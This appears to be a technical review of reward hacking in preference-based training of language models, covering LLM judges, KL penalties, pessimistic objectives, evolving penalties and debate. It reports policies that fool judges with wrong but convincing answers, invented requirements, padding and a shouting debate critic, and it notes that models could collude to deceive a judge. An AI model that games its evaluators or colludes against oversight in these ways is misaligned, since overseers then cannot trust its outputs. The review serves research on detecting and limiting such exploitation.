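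Deceptive answers can also fool judges that were not used in training. Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges built on Alibaba's Qwen3, and the policies' answers fooled OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This result is weaker evidence of a bias common to all vendors than it seems, because the Qwen judges had learned from the verdicts and reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model.

Zhou's experiment is cleaner because the Qwen model trained only on its own verdicts. Of the outside judges, it fooled Meta's Llama least, but Llama still accepted 57% of its wrong answers after training, up from 48% before. A developer using Llama as the second judge would still have seen the model appear to improve.

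If Qwen, Gemma and Llama had made their mistakes independently, about 47% of the wrong answers would have passed all three judges, compared with the 55% that did. Most of the failure therefore comes from how often each judge was wrong on its own, rather than from shared mistakes. After training, 255 wrong answers newly passed all three judges. For 117 of these, no judge had accepted the policy's answer before training.

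A second judge should at least come from a different family than the policy. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank medical conversations, including their own, at four lengths. It estimated that every model, at every length, ranked its own conversations higher than outside judges did. *PRIMEAPE* subtracts the preferences of people and of six unrelated judges from a judge's preferences, and still finds self-preference for most pairs of judge and related model.

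Choosing a second judge with the opposite bias is more useful than choosing one by vendor. In *Judging the Judges*, only Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise answers. If it and a judge that favors long answers both prefer the new policy, length is unlikely to be the reason. This check works only for biases the developer already knows about.

Human comparison remains the most direct check on the oracle, but it is expensive. For each version of the policy being tested, a developer needs about 780 comparisons to distinguish a true preference of 55% from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

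The comparisons also have to use the policy's current answers. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval at first did not correct for length because people showed similar biases on the answers its developers had analysed. Models later gamed the benchmark in ways that people would probably not have rewarded.

Zhou cites earlier studies in which human raters sometimes preferred convincing wrong answers to correct ones, and in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators. On difficult questions, raters without an answer key may therefore be fooled by the same answers as the judge.

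## How much protection do regularisation and pessimism give?

Because exploitation is hard to detect, developers also try to limit it in advance. Regularisation penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Pessimism trains the policy against the least favourable preference function that still fits the human comparisons. Both have improved results in experiments. However, the regularisation penalty does not depend on where the oracle is unreliable, and pessimism guards only against errors caused by a shortage of data.

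### What a KL penalty measures

In the KL-regularised game, training can multiply the odds between any two responses by at most e^(1/τ). Suppose the reference policy gives answers K and L equally often, and the oracle has each of them beating a typical rival 70% of the time. The oracle's estimate for K is based on 10,000 human comparisons, while its estimate for L is a guess about a kind of answer that no rater has seen. The penalty is the same for both, so training makes them more common by the same factor. As Gupta and colleagues point out, KL divergence does not account for the oracle's uncertainty. A stronger penalty would therefore limit K as much as L.

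*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves that staying close to the starting model does not prevent reward hacking. It studies DPO and similar methods in a setting with three possible responses, where the data contain many comparisons of the best response but hardly any of a bad one. If the bad response's true score is one point below that of the response it is compared with, it still wins a single comparison 27% of the time. When it wins, DPO makes the model produce it more often.

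They show that for any penalty strength and any number of comparisons, there are such cases where DPO has at least a 10% chance of producing a policy that scores more than 0.15 below the best available one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The opposite error also occurs. When the starting model is already the best available and a good response loses one of its few comparisons by chance, training makes the model worse. Both proofs assume Bradley–Terry preferences, but a pairwise preference model would learn from the same misleading comparisons.

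A penalty on distance from the starting point can still help if the oracle's errors move the solution too far from that point. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small numerical game in which the true equilibrium lies between the starting point and the faulty oracle's equilibrium, so pulling the solution back towards the start brings it closer to the true one.

For example, suppose the reference policy writes 100 words, people prefer 150, and the oracle's equilibrium is 300. A penalty of the right strength gives 150 words. If people prefer 80 words, the best a penalty can do is keep the policy at 100.

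### Adding a penalty to self-play

SPPO, the self-play method of Wu and colleagues, has no penalty for leaving the original model. Tang and colleagues add one and call the result RSPO (regularized self-play policy optimization). In each round, it minimises

average of [ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(w(y) − 1/2) ]² + λ · R(π, μ)

The average is over responses from the current policy π_t, and w(y) is the estimated win rate of response y against that policy. R measures distance from the reference policy μ, and λ sets its weight. Without the last term, this is SPPO.

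Tang and colleagues tried three measures of distance:

- Reverse KL, KL(π‖μ), is the penalty used so far in this account. It averages over the trained policy's responses.
- Forward KL, KL(μ‖π), averages over the reference policy's responses, so it mainly penalises the policy for dropping answers that the reference policy gives.
- Chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio π/μ itself instead of its logarithm, so it penalises large increases much more heavily.

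If the reference policy produces a trick once in a million answers and training raises its frequency to 1%, reverse KL is about 0.08, forward KL is about 0.01, and chi-squared divergence is about 50. On this basis, chi-squared should protect best against rare tricks, and forward KL should give very little protection.

The experiments ranked them differently. The oracle was PairRM, the small preference model that Wu and colleagues had used. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral-7B. The last column gives self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap, so lower values mean more varied answers.

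| Penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Overlap in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 26.7% | 28.8% | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 25.5% | 32.3% | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 23.2% | 27.9% | 35.4% | 0.714 |

With other starting models, RSPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 38.77% to 43.66% for LLaMA-8B and from 50.54% to 51.83% for Gemma-2B. Reverse KL alone worked best for both models. On LLaMA-8B, RSPO with PairRM also did about as well as SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter oracle, which is some 20 times as large as PairRM.

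The choice of divergence also affected answer length. A stronger forward KL penalty made answers shorter but lowered the win rate. Reverse KL raised the win rate before length correction, and answers grew longer as the penalty became stronger. Tang and colleagues combined the two for Mistral-7B to balance these effects. With both penalties in place, increasing the forward KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 made third-round answers 5% shorter and raised the length-controlled win rate from 32.2% to 35.4%.

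Answers still grew under the combined penalty. They averaged 2,286 characters after three rounds, against 2,163 for SPPO and 1,676 for the starting model. The improvement in the length-controlled win rate therefore didn't come from shorter answers.

Tang and colleagues also ran SPPO for nine rounds without a penalty. The length-controlled win rate peaked at 29.2% in round 3 and had fallen to 22.9% by round 8. Answers grew from 2,051 characters in round 3 to 3,402 in round 9, while the raw win rate stayed between 28% and 31%. They suspect overoptimisation. Reusing prompts may have contributed, since they had three sets of prompts for nine rounds.

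Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. Early stopping doesn't fully explain RSPO's gain, since SPPO never got above 29.2% in nine rounds. But Tang and colleagues compared penalty settings by their AlpacaEval scores and ran SPPO with its default settings, which probably overstates RSPO's advantage somewhat. Their main comparison also ends at round 3, about where SPPO began to decline.

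Liu and colleagues got a less encouraging result over longer training. With single-answer judges that gave verdicts without reasoning, none of the four KL penalty strengths they tested prevented reward hacking. The two findings are compatible, because a penalty can raise the policy's peak score without preventing a later decline. Tang and colleagues measured whether a penalty makes the policy better after three rounds, while Liu and colleagues measured whether the gold judge's scores eventually fell.

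### Training against the worst plausible oracle

Pessimism makes use of what the data leave open. Gupta and colleagues first fit a preference model to the human comparisons in the usual way. They then consider every preference function that explains the comparisons almost as well:

𝒫 = { p : L(p) ≤ L(p_fit) + c }

L(p) is the average of −log(probability that p gives to the recorded choice), and p_fit is the function with the lowest L. The constant c sets how far a function's L may exceed L(p_fit) for the function to be in the set. The set should be large enough to include the true preference.

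Suppose people compared two answers 100 times and preferred the first answer in 70 of the comparisons. With c = 0.02, the set allows any probability from about 0.60 to 0.79. With 10,000 comparisons and the same 70% share, c = 0.0002 gives similar confidence, and the range narrows to 0.69 to 0.71. If nobody compared the two answers, L does not depend on them and the set allows every value from 0 to 1. In a neural network the ranges are usually narrower, because comparisons of similar answers also restrict what the network can predict.

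The natural pessimistic version of the game is a max–min–min problem:

max over π, min over π′, min over p in 𝒫, of [ p(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π‖μ) + τ · KL(π′‖μ) ]

The policy π now has to do well against the strongest opponent π′ under the least favourable preference function p.

This breaks the symmetry that self-play relies on. In the ordinary game, one player's win rate is one minus the other's, so both players face the same problem. But if 𝒫 allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.7 that y beats y′, the worst case for y is 0.4 and the worst case for y′ is 0.3, which add up to 0.7 rather than 1. The policy and its opponent then have different best strategies, and playing a policy against itself no longer solves the game.

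### How pessimism can favour untested answers

Gupta and colleagues demonstrate another problem with the max–min–min objective, using three responses and no KL penalty. The data establish with certainty that people always prefer y1 to y2. Nobody has compared y3 with either of them, so 𝒫 allows any preference between y3 and the other two.

| Policy | Worst case | Win rate in that case |
|---|---|---|
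| Always y1 | opponent answers y3, which always beats y1 | 0 |
| Always y3 | opponent answers y1, which always beats y3 | 0 |
| Half y1, half y2 | opponent answers y3, which beats both | 0 |
| Half y1, half y3 | opponent answers y1 or y3, which beats the other | 1/4 |

No policy can guarantee a win rate above one quarter. If the opponent always answers y3 and y3 beats everything else, the policy scores only when it also answers y3, and each of those ties counts as half a win. Its win rate is therefore half the probability it gives to y3. Similarly, if the opponent always answers y1 and y1 beats everything else, the win rate is half the probability given to y1. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one is no more than one half, and the win rate in that case is at most one quarter.

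The pessimistic solution therefore answers y3 half the time, although there is no evidence that y3 is any good. Let γ be the true probability that people prefer y1 to y3. A policy that always answers y1 then beats the pessimistic one with probability

½ · ½ + ½ · γ = 1/4 + γ/2

Gupta and colleagues give y1's win rate against the pessimistic policy as 1/2 + γ/2, which can't be right. At γ = 1, y1 would always win, but the pessimistic policy also answers y1 half the time, which produces a tie. The formula also contradicts their proof that the policy wins at least a quarter of comparisons in the worst case. The correct win rate at γ = 1 is 75%.

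However, the damage grows with the number of responses missing from the data. If k are missing, the same reasoning gives y1 and each missing response a probability of 1/(k + 1). With nine missing, the policy gives one of them 90% of the time. If people always prefer y1 to the missing responses, the policy loses to y1 in 95% of comparisons. For a language model, nearly all possible responses are missing from the data.

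Pessimism about scalar scores doesn't have this problem, because it gives an untested response a low score and the policy avoids it. In the pairwise game, the opponent can answer with the untested response, and pessimism counts this as a win for the opponent. The policy therefore has to include that response to secure at least some ties.

### Restricting the opponent

Gupta and colleagues fix this by limiting the opponent to responses that the data cover. In the example, the opponent can then answer only y1 or y2. Always answering y1 ties with y1 and beats y2, so its worst-case score is one half and it becomes the solution.

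For larger problems, they define a set of covered policies, for which any two functions in 𝒫 make similar predictions. When two covered policies play each other, the average squared disagreement between the functions is at most C times the average on pairs of responses from the data. The set includes any policy that gives no response more than √C times as often as that response appears in the data.

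They then prove that the resulting policy beats every covered policy at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε)

of the time according to the true preferences, where ε is the largest average disagreement between two functions in 𝒫 on pairs from the data. The proof has four steps:

1. The true preference function belongs to 𝒫, so the policy's true win rate against a covered opponent is at least its worst-case win rate.
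2. The policy has the best worst case of all policies. It therefore does at least as well in the worst case as π°, the equilibrium of the true game among covered policies.
3. According to the true preferences, π° wins at least half the time against any covered opponent.
4. Its worst case can fall below one half only by the disagreement between the true function and another function in 𝒫, which the definition of coverage limits.

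The last step is looser than necessary. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the square of their difference is no larger than the difference. This improves the guarantee to 1/2 − √(Cε). The table compares the two bounds.

| C | Responses may be this much more common than in the data | ε | Published guarantee | Improved guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 0.01 | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 2 times | 0.001 | 37% | 44% |
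| 100 | 10 times | 0.001 | none | 18% |
| 100 | 10 times | 0.0001 | 30% | 40% |

The equivalent guarantee without pessimism required the oracle to be accurate on whatever responses the trained policy gives. With pessimism, the functions only have to agree on pairs like those in the data, and a developer can check this. But the guarantee covers only opponents that resemble the data, and it is weak if all the responses in the data are mediocre. The proof also leaves out the KL penalty.

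### P3O and PRPO

No one can search through all preference functions and covered policies for a real language model, so Gupta and colleagues developed an approximation, P3O (pessimistic preference-based policy optimization). It replaces the restriction on the opponent with an extra KL penalty that pulls the opponent towards the policy that produced the data. The best opponent then has an exact formula, but the formula contains the logarithm of an average over responses, and estimates of that logarithm from small training batches are biased. P3O therefore mixes a moving average of the policy's past versions with the data policy and uses the result as the opponent. It also replaces the set 𝒫 with a penalty that keeps the preference model's predictions close to p_fit on pairs from the data.

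A training step works as follows:

1. The policy and the opponent write responses, and the current preference model compares them.
2. The policy's parameters move in the direction that raises its win rate.
3. The preference model's parameters move in the direction that lowers the sum of the policy's win rate and λ times the penalty for departing from p_fit on the data.
4. The opponent moves slightly towards the new policy.

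The third step distinguishes P3O from Nash-EMA. Suppose the preference model gives the policy's long answers a 0.70 chance of winning. If lowering this figure would lower the model's predictions on human-labelled pairs by the same amount, the penalty is severe. At λ = 32, the value used for summarisation, the optimal reduction is then only about 0.7 percentage points. If the predictions on labelled pairs would move only a tenth as much, the optimal reduction is 100 times larger, at about 66 points, which leaves the long answers with about a 0.04 chance of winning. The step therefore removes preferences that the model has merely extrapolated and keeps those that the human data firmly support.

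PRPO (pessimistic reward-based policy optimization) takes the same steps with a scalar reward model, whose scores it adjusts against the policy.

Pessimism made the KL penalty nearly unnecessary in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. P3O and PRPO maintained their quality during training with a KL weight of 0.00001, at which DPO and REINFORCE became much worse. However, the developer still has to tune λ. Gupta and colleagues tried seven values on summarisation, and a value that is too large would leave the oracle practically fixed, as in Nash-EMA.

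The proof doesn't apply to P3O. P3O maximises an upper bound on the pessimistic objective, which doesn't necessarily improve the policy's worst case. In the language-model experiments, Gupta and colleagues removed the extra regularisation that pulls the opponent towards the data, because the reference policy and the data policy were similar. The results therefore support adjusting the oracle during training, but they don't test the restriction on the opponent.

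Gupta and colleagues did test it in a separate experiment with three responses. They drew 500 pairs from a known preference function, varied how often the third response appeared from 0% to 20%, and searched a grid of policies, opponents and preference functions. When the third response was bad and rare in the data, weakly tying the opponent to the data gave consistently good results. When the third response was good, non-pessimistic training could do well with even a few comparisons. Pessimism can therefore make a developer miss good answers that raters have rarely seen. The experiment also made 𝒫 just large enough to include the true preferences, which a developer wouldn't know.

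Even an exact solution would protect only against errors that come from limited data. The proof defines the true preference as that of whatever process labelled the comparisons. If the raters consistently rewarded confident mistakes, every function in 𝒫 would do so too, so pessimism wouldn't correct this. The method also needs labelled comparisons and an oracle that the developer can retrain, so it doesn't apply directly to an LLM judge that the developer only prompts.

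### Risk-sensitive preference games

Risk-sensitive preference games, which Horwitz and colleagues introduced in May 2026, address a different weakness, the use of average win rates. Suppose answer S has a 0.5 chance of beating any of the opponent's answers, while answer T has a 0.9 chance against half of them and a 0.1 chance against the rest. Both have an average win rate of 0.5, so the ordinary game scores them equally.

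Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a risk measure, a summary that gives more weight to bad outcomes. One example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share of outcomes. If that share is the worst half, S still gets 0.5 but T gets only 0.1. With R(y) as the risk-adjusted win rate of y against the equilibrium policy, the equilibrium becomes

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( R(y) / τ )

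which is the earlier fixed-point condition with R in place of the win rate.

Self-play still works in this game, unlike in the pessimistic one. The risk measures are translation invariant, meaning that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the measure. The two players' adjusted payoffs for any response therefore differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect what either should do. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique and the same for both players, so training needs only one policy.

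The risk measure can apply to the opponent's answers, to groups such as annotators, to prompts or to the sampling of responses. Applying it to opponents or groups changes the equilibrium, so that an answer most annotators like but a minority strongly dislikes becomes less common. Applying it to prompts or sampling leaves the equilibrium for each prompt unchanged but affects training, for example by giving more weight to prompts on which the policy does badly. Horwitz and colleagues report better safety results with no statistically significant drop in the average win rate.

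None of this protects against errors in the oracle, because the method takes the preference model's probabilities as given. It can even make exploitation more attractive, since a risk measure favours answers that do well against their hardest rivals, and an exploit may work against every rival. Suppose a padded answer exploits the oracle and has a 0.7 chance of beating each rival. An honest answer has a 0.9 chance against half of the rivals and 0.6 against the rest, so it wins 75% of the time on average and scores higher in the ordinary game. If each answer is scored only on the half of the rivals it does worst against, the honest answer gets 0.6 and the padded one still gets 0.7.

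A developer could adapt the method by replacing the annotator groups with several preference models. A trick that works on only one of them would get a low risk-adjusted win rate, but a trick that works on all of them would still look safe.

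## Can correcting the oracle or changing the game prevent exploitation?

Regularisation and pessimism limit how far a policy can follow a faulty oracle, but they add no information about what people prefer. Developers can also try to make the oracle's verdicts more accurate by correcting it with new labels, better training data or written rules, or by changing the game so that a second model challenges each answer. Several of these remedies improved the trained policy in experiments, but none of the experiments shows that exploitation stops, and few used a pairwise oracle in self-play.

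| Remedy | Error it targets | Extra supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling comparisons on which preference models disagree | gaps in the human data | a human verdict on each comparison |
| Adding answers to other prompts to the training data | liking a length or phrase whatever the prompt | none |
| Written rules, including penalties added during training | tricks that a language model can recognise | a model to write the rules and one to check every answer |
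| A second policy that tries to beat the first one's answer | none, since it takes the oracle as correct | none |
| A critic that argues against the answer | mistakes that the judge overlooks by itself | none from people, but a second policy to train |

### Finding the comparisons that the oracle gets wrong

New human labels are most useful for comparisons the oracle gets wrong, but the developer doesn't know which ones those are. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train two language models to search for them. Their oracle is an ensemble that averages the probabilities from five preference models.

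They call a prompt with two responses a preference triplet. A triplet is adversarial if people clearly prefer one response and the ensemble prefers the other. With P* for the true preference and P̄ for the ensemble's average, a triplet is ε-adversarial when

(P*(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2) · (P̄(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2) < 0  and  |P*(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2| > ε

The first condition requires the two probabilities to be on opposite sides of one half, and the second excludes near-ties. If people prefer y 70% of the time and the ensemble predicts 40%, the product is 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02, so the triplet is ε-adversarial for any ε below 0.2.

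During training nobody knows P*, so Formenti and colleagues use the variance of the five predictions instead. Models that learned from different data should agree where the data settle the question and differ where they don't. One policy, the Leader π, writes a response y. The other, the Follower ω, sees the prompt and y and writes a rival y′. The objective is

min over π, max over ω, of the average of Var(x, y, y′)

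and both policies also pay a KL penalty. The Follower learns to write rivals that split the ensemble, and the Leader learns to write responses that are hard to attack in this way. The penalised game has a single solution, in which the Follower's policy is

ω*(y′ | x, y) ∝ ω_ref(y′ | x, y) · exp( Var(x, y, y′) / τ )

This resembles the equilibrium condition of the KL-regularised Nash game, with the variance in place of the win rate, but it is easier to solve because ω* appears on only one side.

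A Follower trained against a fixed Leader could learn strategies that work only against that Leader. When Formenti and colleagues kept the Leader fixed, the Follower obeyed all the checkable instructions in 28% of test prompts, compared with 35% when the Leader changed during training.

The experiments are small. All the models start from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplies the labels as the gold judge. On held-out comparisons, the ensemble agreed with the gold judge 92% of the time in the tenth where its members disagreed least and 59% in the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement therefore helps predict errors, but most errors occur elsewhere. The ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons, and the most disputed tenth contained only about 17% of those errors. If all five models learn the same bias, they agree on the wrong answer and the search misses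 it.

A different warning sign, how close the ensemble's average is to 50%, predicted errors slightly better. It would fail as a training objective, though, because the Follower could maximise it by copying the Leader's response, which would make every preference model predict exactly 50%.

To measure the yield, Formenti and colleagues compared the trained pair of policies with the untrained pair on 800 new prompts, with two triplets per prompt. They counted a triplet as a candidate for labelling if its variance was high enough to place it in the top 10% of the untrained pair's triplets. The gold judge then compared each pair of responses 11 times, in random order.

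| | Trained pair | Untrained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that were errors, as a share of all triplets | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| The same, counting only clear errors (ε = 0.3) | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Errors among all triplets | 19.4% | 34.3% |
| Errors among candidates | 29.7% | about 44% |

The last figure for the untrained pair is an estimate based on the assumption that a tenth of its triplets were candidates, as in the larger sample used to set the threshold.

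Training more than doubled the number of errors found per triplet generated. But human labels cost much more than triplets, and training did not increase the number of errors found per label. Labelling 100 of the trained pair's candidates would reveal about 30 errors, compared with about 34 in 100 untrained triplets chosen at random. The search could still be worthwhile if it found the errors that a policy is most likely to exploit. Formenti and colleagues did not test this, because they did not retrain the preference models on the errors. They say it remains to be shown whether retraining makes the models more robust.

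They also argue that pairwise models may need more labels than scalar ones. Suppose there are K answers, people's preferences fit a scalar score exactly, and each pair receives n labels. A pairwise estimator that treats every pair separately has only n labels for each prediction. A scalar estimator pools all the comparisons that involve an answer, so the bound on its largest error is smaller by a factor of order √K. With 100 answers and 100 labels per pair, their formulas bound the largest error at 0.25 for the pairwise estimator and 0.04 for the scalar one, each with 95% probability.

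The example is unfavourable to pairwise models, because a neural network also generalises from one pair to similar pairs, and because the example has no cycles, which a scalar model cannot represent. But it does show that the flexibility needed to represent cycles also allows more estimation errors, which an optimiser can exploit.

### Answers to the wrong prompt

Developers can also make better use of the comparisons they have already collected. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to stop a pairwise preference model from rewarding features unrelated to the prompt. The preferred response in their training data was the longer one about 60% of the time, so a model could do better than chance by picking the longer response without reading the prompt.

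Liu, Xiong and colleagues added examples in which at least one of the two responses came from a different prompt. They labeled these with two rules, so they needed no new human labels. A response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts tie. A long, neatly formatted answer therefore wins when shown with its own prompt but loses or ties when shown with another. This method produced 14 extra examples for each original comparison, and the researchers kept only those that the original model got wrong by at least 0.2.

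The corrected model, built on Gemma-2-9B, scored 84.2% on RewardBench, a test of preference models, compared with 80.6% for the original. Accuracy rose most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. The next table compares the results of using each model to select a policy's answers or train the policy. Win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0, and lengths are in characters.

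| How the oracle was used | Oracle | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 answers | original | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 answers | corrected | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 answers | original | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 answers | corrected | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | original | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | corrected | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

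Going from 8 answers to 64 matters most for overoptimisation because it increases selection pressure. It added 15 points to the length-controlled win rate with the corrected model and fewer than 4 with the original.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues also claim to prove that the extra examples remove the influence of such features. The claim seems too strong. A model could learn to prefer the answer that fits the prompt and, when both fit, the longer one. That rule is consistent with every added example and still favours length in the comparisons that self-play produces, where both answers fit the prompt. The results suggest, however, that networks don't fully learn this rule.

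The method also targets only features that are independent of the prompt. The policy trained against a pairwise LLM judge invented requirements in its answers, and the method may not help against these because they imitate the user's request. The experiments used best-of-n selection and DPO on answers from the starting model, not self-play, so no policy had several rounds to find new weaknesses.

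### Written rules and penalties that change

The simplest way to correct an LLM judge is to write down what it should reward or punish. Many developers do this with rubrics. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) cite the 2025 report on the Kimi K2 model as an example, but they object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. In earlier experiments, neither rubrics nor a reworded rule against answers crafted to score well protected the single-answer judges. A rule against self-praise is easy to apply, but a judge that accepts an invented policy document as real doesn't recognize that the rule applies.

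Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, writes the rules during training, after the tricks have appeared. It works alongside a scalar reward model:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that scored above their group's average.
2. It proposes penalties, such as one for asking several questions at once, and at most one new penalty joins the active list.
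3. A smaller model checks every response against the list. If h_j(x, y) is 1 when response y shows habit j and 0 otherwise, the reward is

   r(x, y) − 0.5 · Σ h_j(x, y)

4. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it any more.

A 35-billion-parameter model was trained for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. Outside benchmarks scored quality from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

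| | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised peak quality and reduced the later decline to a slight one. The model that wrote the penalties also judged both benchmarks. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the same conversations, and both found a gap at least as large.

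Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, "Okay" spread just as fast until a rule covered it. The method therefore reacts to exploitation but can't prevent it from starting.

The penalty also has to be applied early, because rewards count only relative to the group's average. Once every response in a group shows the habit, the penalty has no effect.

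A developer could apply the same subtraction to a win-rate reward, which Baldo and colleagues did not try, but would need to choose the penalty's weight carefully. In a group of eight, the average reward is 0.5 and the best answer earns at most 1, so a single penalty of 0.5 would bring the best answer down to the average or below.

In a further experiment, they tried to correct the reward model using the habits found in the counselling run. They built about 15,000 comparisons in which a response with none of these habits beat one with at least one, and added them to the 30,000 comparisons used to train the original reward model. The retrained model was as accurate as the original on test data (78.6% against 78.5%). A policy trained against it still got better and then worse on the benchmark while its reward kept rising, and most of the habits it picked up were new.

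This is a warning for the search by Formenti and colleagues, since the errors it finds would be used for the same kind of retraining. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, used a scalar model, and had no person judge the new comparisons. The preferred responses had to score highly with the original reward model, so the new data may have carried over some of that model's other mistakes.

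### A second policy that replies to the first

The Leader and Follower also appear in a method that changes the game itself. In the Nash game both players answer without seeing each other's response. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback, Pásztor and colleagues have the Leader answer first, and the Follower sees that answer and tries to write one that the oracle prefers. Leaving out the KL penalties, the objective is

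max over π, min over ω, of the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x)

where π is again the Leader and ω the Follower. The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first. The Follower gives the reply that does best against the answer in front of it. The Leader, whose answer the Follower will always see, gives the one whose worst comparison is the least bad.

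In the earlier example, 40% of people rank the answers X, Y, Z, 35% rank them Y, Z, X, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. At worst, X is preferred by 40% of people (against Z), Y by 35% (against X) and Z by 25% (against Y). The Leader therefore always answers X and the Follower replies with Z, whereas the Nash equilibrium mixes all three answers.

The Follower is also useful after training, because a user who dislikes the first answer can ask for another. If the three groups are equally large, three draws from the Nash mixture include a given user's favourite answer 70% of the time. A Leader's answer followed by two Follower replies always includes it, because together they cover the whole cycle.

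In experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the Leader did about as well as Nash-MD. The same preference function used in training preferred the Follower's replies to the starting model's in 80% of comparisons, and the Leader's in 73%. Pásztor and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge. The smaller model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower.

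The order was reversed on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check. The Leader followed them in 71.7% of prompts and the Follower in 61.9%, below the starting model's 67.5%. Training didn't cause the Follower's drop, since the starting model scored 59.9% when it had to improve on an earlier answer, but AlpacaEval's win rates did not reflect the drop.

None of this corrects the oracle, so the two faulty oracles from the earlier example can still lead to bad answers. Oracle 1 wrongly ranks B first, so the Leader always answers B, just as in the Nash game. Under Oracle 2, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The Leader then has no reason to prefer one answer to another and might always give C, even though nine in ten people prefer A to C. If the Leader gives A, the best answer, and the user asks for an improvement, the Follower replaces it with C, the worst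 of the three.

### A critic that argues against the answer

In debate training, the second model criticises the first one's answer instead of writing a rival. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes experiments at Google DeepMind that use debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One model, Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and another, Bob, argues that the solution is wrong. An LLM judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether Alice was correct, and that decision provides the training reward. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards Bob. The two policies compete without a pairwise oracle, because the judge doesn't compare two answers.

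The critic gives the judge a specific claim to check, such as the wrong sum that one of the judges in Wang's study missed.

When Alice trained alone against the judge, her reward kept rising while her accuracy rose briefly, peaked and then fell. With Bob, accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the peaks:

(peak with debate − peak with judge alone) / (peak with true answers − peak with judge alone) ≈ 0.45

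To illustrate with invented figures, if training against the judge alone peaked at 60% accuracy and training on the true answers peaked at 80%, debate would reach 69%, leaving more than half of the gap. The experiment used the answer key only to measure accuracy and train the comparison policy, so debate itself needs no human labels or known answers, only the compute to run and train a second policy.

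Bob also exploited the judge. Besides pointing out real mistakes, he wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that the judge must reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of Bob's visible text, accuracy collapsed during training. The accompanying paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), includes a prompt that limits a debater's visible reply to 150 words and hides its reasoning from the judge and the other debater.

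A drawback of the 150-word limit is that a subtle flaw may take longer to explain. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that other debate formats, or rules in the judge's prompt, might help, but they haven't tested either. They attribute part of the problem to the order of play. Bob sees Alice's solution before he writes, so he can tailor his argument to it, whereas Alice has to write a solution that survives any argument.

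The experiments covered only competition mathematics, where the answer key made the decline visible. For open-ended tasks, the proposed substitute for an answer key is a stronger judge kept out of training. gpt-oss-120b shows the weakness of that plan, since it accepted rules that a policy had invented. A critic might have exposed those rules by telling the judge that the user never mentioned them.

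A pairwise version could give the judge a critique of each answer. Eight answers would need eight critiques, which the judge could reuse across all 28 comparisons. Each critic would gain by making the answer it critiques look worse than the other one, so the shouting that swayed the single-answer judge could also sway a pairwise judge. Debate also depends on the two models working against each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before models become misaligned.
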